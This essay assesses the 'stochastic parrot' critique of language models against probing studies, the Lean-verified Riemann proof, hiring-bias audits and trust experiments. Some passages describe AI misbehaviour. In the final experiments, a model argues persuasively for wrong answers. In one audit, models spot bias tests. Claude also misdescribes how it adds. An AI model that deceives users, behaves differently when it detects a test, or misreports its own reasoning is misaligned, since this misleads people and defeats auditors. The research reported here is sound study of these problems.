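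Bender and colleagues tie accountability closely to meaning. In a footnote to the defining passage, they discuss programs that steer a language model towards a certain style or topic. They write that such steering is not communicative intent, and that one way to see the difference is to ask whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of the output. But a firm could guarantee its model's arithmetic and pay for every mistake. Somebody would then be accountable, yet the model would be unchanged, and the guarantee would hardly have given it an intent. Accountability depends on contracts, courts and company policy. That makes it a poor test for meaning, but it also means that no engineering progress will resolve the paper's complaint.

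### What the authors say now

Bender's refusal to place models on a scale is connected to her argument, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces, which makes them sound like one technology. If no such single technology exists, a general scale has nothing to measure.

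Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by their functionality, meaning what people build them or use them to do. In those terms, one can say that a program returns the right sum for 99 percent of inputs and that last year's program returned it for 80 percent. Bender's rejection of a general scale of capability gives her no reason to reject a scale like this one, which covers a single task.

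Bender has not always avoided capability claims. During the 2024 interview, an interviewer read out advice from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had told students to instruct a language model to clone TikTok, capture its users and steal its music. Bender replied that this showed "complete ignorance about how large language models work" and that you can't instruct a model to do that. Part of her reasoning was that a social network's value lies in its people, which is true however well a model writes code. The rest of her reply is a claim about what models cannot do, based on how they work.

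She also said that a model only works out a likely next word, and that if the result is true, "that's by chance". She may have meant that nothing in the system aims at truth, which a sceptic about machine minds can accept. But if she meant that true results are coincidences, GPT-3 got two-digit sums right too often for that. The following month she gave a talk called *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. Whether that is good advice must depend partly on how often the answers are right.

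Mitchell takes a narrower view in *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, published in March 2026. She writes that the phrase refers to language models and does not apply to every AI system. This fits the wording of the 2021 definition, which describes "an LM". On her account, a program that passes a sum to a calculator and copies out the result would contain a stochastic parrot without being one. But in the 2024 interview, Bender called the AI summary at the top of Google's results "a stochastic parrot thing", and that product combines a language model with a search engine. She and Mitchell seem to disagree about whether the phrase covers a whole system that includes a language model.

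Mitchell also describes the phrase as a warning against assuming that a fluent model is intelligent, which people do because they associate fluent language with intelligence. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that this is a real problem but doubts that the phrase was coined to make that point. Mitchell's warning is only about fluency as evidence of intelligence, and it leaves open what a model's performance on arithmetic or proofs would show.

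### Readers who test it and readers who interpret it

The LessWrong essay treats the phrase as a bundle of hypotheses. It separates seven, asks of each whether evidence could refute it, and gives a verdict:

| What "stochastic parrot" might mean | Verdict in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* | Found in the 2021 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| The model only follows transition statistics between tokens ("Markovian") | Dead | No |
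| Its competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead | Yes |
| It has the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Yes |
| It cannot really update its beliefs | Dead | No |
| It has no real goals | Ill | No |
| It has no accountability or social role | Caged and unkillable | Yes |
| It lacks some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable | No |

The last column follows the essay's judgement about what the paper combines. The essay objects that people who mean different things can all agree that models are "just stochastic parrots", and that a critic refuted on one version of the claim can move to another without saying so. That objection seems fair, and it applies just as much to defenders of the models who refute the crudest version and then declare the whole critique refuted.

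The essay is less convincing when it maintains that the definition describes a "Markovian" model even though the paper's argument goes further. But "Stochastic Parrots" contrasts older programs, which usually look back five words or fewer, with newer ones that can stay on a topic for paragraphs. A commenter makes a similar point and suggests a weaker reading, that a model trained only on text does nothing except predict tokens. Strictly speaking, any model that predicts the next token from a fixed-length window is a Markov chain, though one with an enormous number of states, so calling a model "Markovian" tells us very little about what it can represent.

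Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, goes through the passage sentence by sentence and takes the phrase to mean roughly that systems produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. He writes that a model has no particular message to send and that the user's prompt sets a "pinball machine" in motion. He also raises an obvious objection to the paper's reasoning, which is that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve the surface of that sharing but lose the intent.

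Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept that the text involves no model of the reader, because a whole industry now adjusts these systems to an imagined reader, partly through human feedback. He more readily accepts that it involves no model of the world. If a model can check live data and correctly report that a train has left, he thinks this makes it more useful without changing much "at the level of meaning", since the train's position reaches the model as text. But the model would have written something else if the train had been late, and most people who ask whether a system has a model of the world want to know about that kind of dependence. Salvaggio moves the question to the level of meaning, where such evidence can't count against the denial of a world model, but the denial then has no implications for what the system can do.

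### How well the denial fits the 2021 text

Bender's account fits the phrase "stochastic parrot" quite well. The label applies to word-counting programs as well as GPT-3, so it doesn't indicate how capable either is. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also did not predict that scores would stop rising.

Reading the phrase as only a description fits the surrounding paragraphs less well. Evidence can refute a description, as anatomists refuted the description of the whale as a fish. The claims that a system has no model of the world, or that no understanding takes place when it answers test questions, are also either true or false, and the authors offered test results to support them. Their introduction also says that one purpose of the critique is to reduce hype that misleads people "regarding the capabilities of these LMs", and correcting an overestimate requires some view of what the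 models can do.

So the paper does make empirical claims, but it doesn't name a task that models would never manage, and no single impressive result would refute everything in it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no bearing on whether a model means what it writes or who answers for its mistakes. But the proof is hard to reconcile with the paper's word "haphazardly", because a single invalid step in its 17.4 million lines would have made the checker reject it.

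## How has the claim fared when tested?

Experiments can test two of the 2021 paper's claims: that a language model contains no model of the world, and that it succeeds only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form. When Bender and colleagues wrote the paper, some striking evidence supported the second claim.

### Test scores and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a test of whether a system can follow an argument. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to pick which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.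 People with no training averaged 80 percent correct, and BERT got 77 percent in its best run. This surprised Niven and Kao because the test doesn't supply the background knowledge about search engines and monopolies that a person would use.

They found the explanation in the wording. When only one of the two statements contained "not", that statement was right 61 percent of the time, and other common words were weaker clues. They then retrained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim and the reason, and it still reached 71 percent even though it had no argument to follow. Finally, they added a copy of each test question with the claim reversed, which made the other statement the right one, so that no single word favoured either answer. BERT's best score dropped to 53 percent and its average to 50, the score expected from guessing.

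This is good evidence that BERT had not learned from these questions how to follow arguments, but weaker evidence about what a language model could learn. The training set had only 1,210 questions, and training rewards anything that predicts the answer, so BERT was bound to learn a cue as useful as "not". A model that works from a prompt, as GPT-3 does, is given at most a handful of a test's questions beforehand, so it has little chance to learn which words predict the answers unless the test has leaked into its training text.

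### The octopus paper's own prompts

Bender and Koller had tested GPT-2 on "Three plus five equals" and on some messages from the bear story. GPT-2 got the sum wrong or didn't answer it, and its advice about the bear was incoherent.

Later models did better on both the arithmetic and the bear prompt. GPT-3 got the sums right in 2020, but Gwern Branwen had to rework the bear prompt carefully before the model gave passable advice. Today's chatbots handle both at the first attempt. The correct sums refute what Bender and Koller had said about pure language models, but the bear advice is harder to interpret. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that GPT-3's training text almost certainly included something like the US National Park Service's guidance on bears, so GPT-3 may have done little more than recall it.

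GPT-2's failures were ambiguous too. A model trained to continue web text produces a likely continuation, which need not be a true one. In an experiment by Allyson Ettinger that Michael discusses, BERT's first choice for completing "A robin is a ..." was "bird", and its first two choices for "A robin is not a ..." were "robin" and "bird". BERT may have failed to understand "not", but its answers could also reflect what people write. People rarely state the obvious, and "pigs fly" is probably a more common phrase than "pigs walk". So a model could have learned a fact from its training text and still not produce it when given an opening like this. Output alone, whether good or bad, doesn't establish how a model produced it, and researchers began to examine the models' internal workings.

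### A game board inside a model

The researchers started with Othello, a two-player game whose eight-by-eight board is small enough to check completely. Each move must place a disc so that it traps a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on which player holds which squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style model with 25 million parameters, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists never mention a board, colours or rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99 percent of the model's moves are legal. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

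Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. Its only input was Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes the moves. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They explain that this does not yet prove that the activations encode the board, because the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to work out the board.

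A simpler probe makes that unlikely. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ for each state $k$ that a square could be in,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h,$$

and picks the state with the highest $s_k$. That is too little machinery to play through a game. Linear probes did badly at first, when researchers trained them to tell black from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered that the model records something else: whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This makes sense for a model that has to predict both players' moves in turn. With the new labels, linear probes worked very well. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured an accuracy of 90.8 percent after the first of the model's eight layers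 and 99.5 percent from the sixth onwards.

Researchers might be able to read a board from the model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, so both teams tested this by editing the board. They changed the activations so that, according to the probe, one disc had switched owners, and left the list of moves as it was. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the edited board. Since the input was the same, the change must have come from the internal board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy.

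Othello-GPT learned only by predicting the next symbol in lists of Othello moves, without anyone sharing thoughts with it. Yet it built a representation of the state of the board, which those lists never mention, and it uses that representation to choose its output. This refutes the idea that such training cannot produce a world model. A defender of Bender and Koller can fairly reply that this world is tiny, that the list of moves determines it completely, and that Othello-GPT would not recognise a physical Othello set.

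### Models that get the route right and the map wrong

The best evidence on the other side comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first warn that a high rate of legal moves may mean very little. Their example is Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where play continues until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, and keeps no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

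They propose a stricter test. Suppose two different histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same situation, and let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model treats as possible after $s$. In the main experiments, a continuation counted as possible if the model gave each step a probability above 1 percent. A model that tracks the situation correctly should satisfy

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

Vafa and colleagues applied this to models they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan trips. One model learned from the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off points, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But when two routes had reached the same corner with the same destination, the first model accepted the same continuations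 only 10 percent of the time, and even the third did so only 50 percent of the time.

They also tried to draw the street map implied by the third model's routes. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone could not explain the difference. When the experimenters forced detours by replacing 1 percent of turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the shortest-route model's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 66 percent.

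Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map of Manhattan inside the model that had learned from random wandering. Each intersection has its own direction in the model's activations. To check that the model uses these directions, they subtracted the one for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8 percent of trials when they used random intersections instead.

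The errors arise because the model represents about 4,500 intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. On long trips far from the destination, which training hardly covered, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can override it. The model's map is good, but its record of the taxi's position on the map becomes wrong. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct position during the trip, the share of trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The score on the test of equivalent histories rose from 0.52 to 0.69, a clear gain that still leaves a good part of the failure unrepaired.

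For the models trained on efficient routes, the newer work supports the pessimistic verdict. The first three columns of figures in this table come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues:

| Trained on | Legal next turns | Same continuations after equivalent routes | Valid trips with 10% adversarial detours | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered by a probe |
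|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 10% | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| Varied shortest routes | about 100% | 5% | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99.6% | 89% |

Vafa and colleagues found the same split when they tested two of the original Othello models. The one trained on artificial games passed the stricter tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed both. Good players, like efficient drivers, explore only a small part of what the rules allow. This matters for language models because people also leave out what everybody knows when they write. But the web covers far more situations than championship records do, so nobody can tell from these small models how complete a large model's picture of the world is.

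Vafa and colleagues also tested some large language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, its answers about which further clues were possible matched only 21 percent of the time. GPT-4 got a perfect score on the puzzles without reliably grasping the situation they describe, though it dates from 2023 and newer models may do better.

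### Planning inside a chatbot

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. They broke its activations down into "features", patterns that each tend to represent one recognisable thing, and followed how these features influence one another.

In one experiment on rhyme, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended sensibly in "green". So the model had planned the last word and chose the earlier words to lead up to it, even though it produces text one token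 at a time. This fits badly with the claim that language models are "haphazardly stitching" text together. It doesn't show that the model has communicative intent, since planning a rhyme is different from wanting to tell somebody something.

The same researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the answer roughly, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Both sides can cite this result, because the model has a working procedure for addition that nobody taught it, but its explanation looks very much like a repetition of what people write about addition. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

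### Instructions that go against familiar wording

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about form by examining only models' output, on tasks that should mislead a system relying on familiar word patterns. They described invented languages to models in ordinary English, gave no examples, and picked rules whose correct results look unlike normal text. Some tasks tested whether a model behaves differently when told to use a feature than when the prompt only mentions it. Others made a usual connection between words irrelevant, or asked for a translation that the researchers could check against an answer key.

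Zimmerman and colleagues ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instruction, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the key exactly. Llama, the only model without extra training in following instructions, showed the weakest shifts. Familiar wording still strongly influenced what the models wrote. Other tests found a similar effect in GPT-4. On tasks with only one right answer, it was more often correct when that answer was a probable piece of text.

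The experiment by Zimmerman and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than their paper's title suggests. They set out to refute what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis (the idea that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model does). Their results are strong evidence against it. But Bender and colleagues wrote about "manipulating linguistic form", which is a much broader category. For example, someone could follow a rule for rearranging the words of an unknown language without learning what any of them refer to. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that everything in their study is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count.

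### Why computer-checked proofs matter

Bender and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", so a person who grades a model's advice about bears may be filling in gaps that the model left. The same problem affects all evidence from a model's prose.

A proof checker such as Lean does not fill in gaps in a proof. It accepts a proof that $3 + 5 = 8$ and rejects any attempt to prove that $3 + 5 = 9$, however fluent or persuasive the surrounding comments are.

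The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 had to pass this examination. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Lean's own community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the result with further checks, which also covered a later version of only 76,000 lines. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Nor could a model that is merely right most of the time write such a thing in one go. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99 percent chance of being valid, all of them would be valid with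 probability

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that consults the checker as it works can repair its mistakes along the way, but it still has to come up with the repairs.

Somebody still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement too. Alpöge also contributed to the search. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't show what a language model can do entirely alone, but it does rule out generous interpretation by readers as the source of the success. Mathematics is unusual in having a checker like Lean. No program can certify advice about bears, and a model that is reliable where Lean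 can correct it may be much less reliable elsewhere.

### What success leaves open

Critics reply that performance, however good, does not show understanding. Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, made this reply in 2015. Asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed, she said the challenge would then be "not the test we thought it was". She was right. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, systems later scored over 90 percent on it while performing at chance on other tests of language, and researchers found give-away cues in the questions. Michael adds that anyone who always gives this answer has closed themselves off from all evidence. The reply is convincing when somebody can point to the shortcut, as Niven and Kao did. A shortcut of that kind could not have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there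 were no ready-made answers to choose between.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept much of the critics' premise but reject the parrot metaphor for current language models. They think it suited early models, and they agree that current ones lack grounding and a full understanding of the concepts they use. But models that write out intermediate steps, test them and correct themselves can solve problems that people solve by reasoning, and Kempt and Lavie count this as reasoning of a limited and brittle kind. On their view, the critics may be right that models lack understanding but wrong to expect this to keep them from difficult intellectual work. Their argument is weaker where they repeat the common view that language models have no internal map of the world, since Beckmann and colleagues found a literal one.

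These experiments refute the flat claim that language models have no world model. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that a model's picture of the world may be patchy or poorly used and that correct answers on ordinary cases don't reveal where it will fail. The claim about form was right about BERT on the argument test but wrong about three plus five, where Bender and Koller made it specific enough to check. Its general wording is too loose for any of these results to refute, so a user can't use it to predict which tasks a model will get wrong.

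## How does the parrot picture lead to bias and misleading fluency?

Bender and colleagues use two chains of reasoning to explain most of the harms they describe. The first connects who writes on the web to the stereotypes readers meet in a model's output, and the second explains how the way people read leads them to trust text that nobody takes responsibility for. Both include the picture of a system without meaning, but many of the steps would also hold for a system that understood every word.

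### From the web to the reader

The argument about bias begins with who writes online. Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write more of the web than their numbers would suggest. Some sites are even more skewed. Men make up 67 percent of Reddit's users, and surveys found that only 8.8 to 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the senders' accounts up.

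Developers then choose which pages to collect. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, so Reddit users in effect chose it. Some older people prefer to write about age discrimination on blogs, but few other sites link to these blogs, so a collection built by following links will tend to miss them.

Filtering narrows the text further. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, and trained a classifier to keep the pages that most resembled Wikipedia, books or GPT-2's training data. The tastes of Reddit's users therefore influenced which pages were kept, even pages that none of them had linked to. The filter for the text behind Google's Switch-C was cruder. It removed pages containing any of about 400 forbidden words. The list includes words about sex and a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. It also includes "twink", slang for a young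 gay man, which helps explain why pages by LGBTQ communities disappear. The filter also removes pages where people use a reclaimed slur about themselves.

A model trained on the remaining text learns which words go together. Hutchinson and colleagues found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. A model can also exaggerate a pattern. If 80 percent of the training sentences about nurses use "she", a model that always picks the most probable word will write "she" every time.

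Biased output may hurt readers who belong to the group it targets, and it may confirm other readers' prejudices, leading them to treat people worse. Some of the output ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. If a model sorts job applications, people may never see the bias, including the applicants it rejects.

Bender and colleagues also warn that models can fall behind social change, a problem they call "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or revised articles about earlier ones. A model trained before these changes would keep repeating the older accounts, as would every product built on it. In 2021 it seemed unlikely that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Movements that journalists ignore, or cover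 only when protests turn violent, may never be well represented in the training data.

Documentation debt makes these problems harder to fix. Without a record of where the text came from, nobody can tell which groups are missing or trace a bad association to its source. The paper therefore recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start.

### Where the argument about bias needs a parrot

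Who writes the text, what developers collect and what they filter out don't depend on whether the model understands what it reads. Learning a prejudice doesn't require a lack of understanding either, since people pick up prejudices from texts they fully understand.

The parrot picture matters at the next step, when the model turns its training text into output. A person who has read a thousand insulting descriptions of a group may meet a member of that group and reconsider, or notice that the descriptions contradict one another. A parrot can't reconsider what it repeats, and if a model can only recombine what it has seen, the only way to change its output is to change its training text. Bender and colleagues quote Birhane and Prabhu on feeding AI systems on the world's beauty, ugliness and cruelty: "expecting it to reflect only the beauty is a fantasy".

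This explains why most of the paper's advice on bias is about choosing and documenting text. The paper mentions further training as a possible way to update an old model, but even there it emphasizes finding the right text.

### Later training changes the output without changing the corpus

The feedback training that turned language models into chatbots changes what a model does with the text it originally learned from, but not the text itself. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, measured the effect by comparing two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both had learned from the same text, but only one had gone through the later training, which developers call alignment. The researchers asked each version outright how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The unaligned version gave a biased answer 49.6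 percent of the time and the aligned version 8.1 percent, so alignment had removed most of the open prejudice.

A less direct test gave the opposite result. The researchers asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver". Random pairing would have put "black" with the bad word half the time. The unaligned model did so 64.1 percent of the time, and the aligned model 91.4 percent. The researchers then examined a smaller Llama 3 model and found that after alignment, it mostly represented "black" and "white" in this task as colours. They suspect that its training against racism was therefore never triggered. When they replaced the model's activations for the two words with activations from a phrase about race, the rate at which it paired "black" with the bad word fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

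It is unclear how much of that 91.4 percent is racial prejudice. A model that reads "black" as a colour could pair it with "revolver" without any racial bias, and when Sun and colleagues specified that they meant colours, the figure barely changed. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model showed the bias only 38.5 percent of the time, which is less than chance. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) describes a milder pattern in two small Llama 3.2 models, where more alignment reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias roughly unchanged.

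Hiring is a better test because the answers could cost someone a job. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models screen applicants for about 6,000 real American job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Its gap in favour of White names was therefore

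$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1\%.$$

An earlier field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, though two of these results could easily be due to chance. The pattern for gender was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and most later models favouring women.

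Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the gap favoured White names in 2023 and slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and the 2026 model had no measurable gap. If a model only parroted its data, the gap should reverse only if the data did, and it is hard to believe that the web's treatment of Black applicants reversed within about a year. The change also fits badly with value-lock. Gao and colleagues suspect that the later training is responsible, but they did not test this, and their audit includes only one model from 2023. If feedback caused the change, the people who write the guidelines and rate the answers now matter as much as the people who write the web. Outsiders usually know even less about them, so the case that "Stochastic Parrots" makes for documentation applies to feedback too.

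Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in five current models. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, and again varied only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was at least as large as any demographic difference they measured.

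The researchers had to hide the comparison to get a usable ranking. When they showed the models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test for bias. The equal rankings don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby. But an auditor who uses this obvious design will learn nothing about how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical.

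Even a well-hidden audit can find only the biases its designers look for. Bender and colleagues warned that auditors need to know in advance which groups to test for, and that these differ between cultures. Both hiring audits signalled race and gender through names, using categories familiar in the United States. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their result may not carry over to dialect, citing earlier work in which Hofmann and colleagues found that models respond less favourably to indirect signs of race than to an explicit mention. A finding of no bias by name therefore doesn't show how a model treats somebody who writes in African American English.

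### Should developers clean the corpus at all?

Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of the paper but objected to the idea that a good language model leaves out the ugly parts of language. He argued that a model that had never seen a slur could not detect abuse, and that historians who train a model on old texts want it to keep the prejudices in them. He thought developers could often deal with unwanted output in the product built around the model, which is closer to what they later did. He also complained that the paper presented a left-leaning, North American view without admitting it.

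The paper partly answers that complaint. It states that building a definition of, say, sexually inappropriate language into software is "necessarily political", even for developers who keep things as they are. It also objects to the list of 400 words, partly because deleting every page with a taboo word also deletes what people say in their own defence. In an update, Goldberg conceded that readers could take the section on harms as a list of things to watch out for, without instructions on how models should behave. He did not object to it on that reading, which several commenters thought was the right one.

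One commenter, who signed as MadamePratolungo, objected that Goldberg was treating web text as if it were the world. GPT-3 had learned to associate Muslims with violence, which misdescribes about two billion people. Goldberg replied that he meant only that text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit, and that whether this is a fault depends on what someone wants the model for. He is right about a model that a historian uses to study how people write. His reply is less helpful for a general chatbot, because its users want to know about Muslims rather than how people on Reddit describe them.

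Michael Lissack (2021), in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, asked who would be wise enough to choose the text. He worried that careful selection would shut out the unexpected, and that a model trained this way could end up limiting what scientists are allowed to discuss. The worry is reasonable, but existing corpora were selected too. Somebody wrote the list of 400 words, and OpenAI treated a link on Reddit as a sign of quality. Documentation would at least let other people see and dispute these choices.

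Bender said in January 2022 that no dataset or model is completely unbiased and that the aim is to reduce harm. She recommended building for a particular community, whose members can tell the developers what might go wrong. She argued that a system meant for every situation would have to be fair in all of them, which is impossible. Companies have since built such general-purpose systems. The hiring audits illustrate her point, since each covers only a few of the decisions that people might hand over to the same model.

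### From fluent text to misplaced trust

The argument about fluency is mainly about readers, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A language model produces text that is fluent and stays on topic for paragraphs.
2. People read it as they read text by other people, forming an idea of the writer and of what the writer meant.
3. They take it for granted that somebody answers for what the text says.
4. Nobody does.
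5. So they trust the text more than they have reason to.

The second and third steps describe people and require very little of the machine. Stone and Stojnić recall ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to caricature a psychotherapist. It used simple rules to turn whatever the user typed into a follow-up question, and users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener.

The fourth step uses the parrot picture. If the system means nothing by its words and nobody else has adopted them, then a reader who looks for the intention behind them is mistaken. But the step doesn't depend on the parrot picture, because it would also hold for a system that understood everything it wrote but whose maker refused to answer for any of it. In the paper, accountability helps people interpret words as well as guaranteeing their truth. Bender and colleagues argue that people need to know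 who is speaking to work out what words mean, and they quote the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them".

Misleading fluency also makes bias more harmful. A stereotype in a well-written paragraph reads like somebody's considered opinion, so it persuades more people than it would in a garbled sentence.

### The arrest and the recruiting forum

The paper's two most vivid examples of this danger involve people who did intend something. In the first, Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" post, and Israeli police arrested him because of it. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that this case differs from the others because the post had an author who meant something by it. The police mistook the software's words for his and held him accountable for them.

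A careless human interpreter could have caused the same arrest, but the police could have questioned an interpreter. Someone who barely knows a language also usually sounds like it, while fluent software gives no such warning. The mistranslated post was only a couple of words long, so the case isn't evidence of what happens in longer texts, which "Stochastic Parrots" treats as the greater concern.

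The second example comes from McGuffie and Newhouse, who studied how extremists might use GPT-3. In one test, GPT-3 answered questions about a Russian mercenary group and gave a detailed career for its commander, including his year of birth and a seat in parliament. They also got it to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. They reported getting all their examples on the first or second attempt. Bender and colleagues draw on this study to warn that some visitors to forums full of imaginary sympathisers might join, and that some of those might turn violent.

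GPT-3's lack of understanding hardly matters here. Whoever runs the message board wants every post to have an effect, and the visitor is mistaken about how many people are speaking. Paid writers could create the same illusion at much greater expense, and a model that understood what draws people to extremism would probably do it better. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write the posts, but the paper leaves open whether the posts would win any recruits.

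### How much do people trust fluent text?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on this, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The fifth conversation tested how much they trusted it by then.

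When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they followed the helpful adviser 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, which Jones and colleagues do not count as a real difference. Feedback didn't always stop people from following a model that had been wrong. The first experiment ended on a question that the participant felt unsure about. After seeing the model get four questions wrong in a row, 61 percent still let it change their answer, compared with about 40 percent who might have switched from indecision alone.

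The experiments also suggest that the conversation itself was persuasive, because people were much less likely to change their answer when the model merely stated which option was correct. People were also bad at judging the intention behind the words. In the first experiment, the unhelpful model was following instructions to mislead participants. They noticed that it was often wrong, but on a seven-point scale they rated honest error (5.7) about as likely as deliberate deception (5.9).

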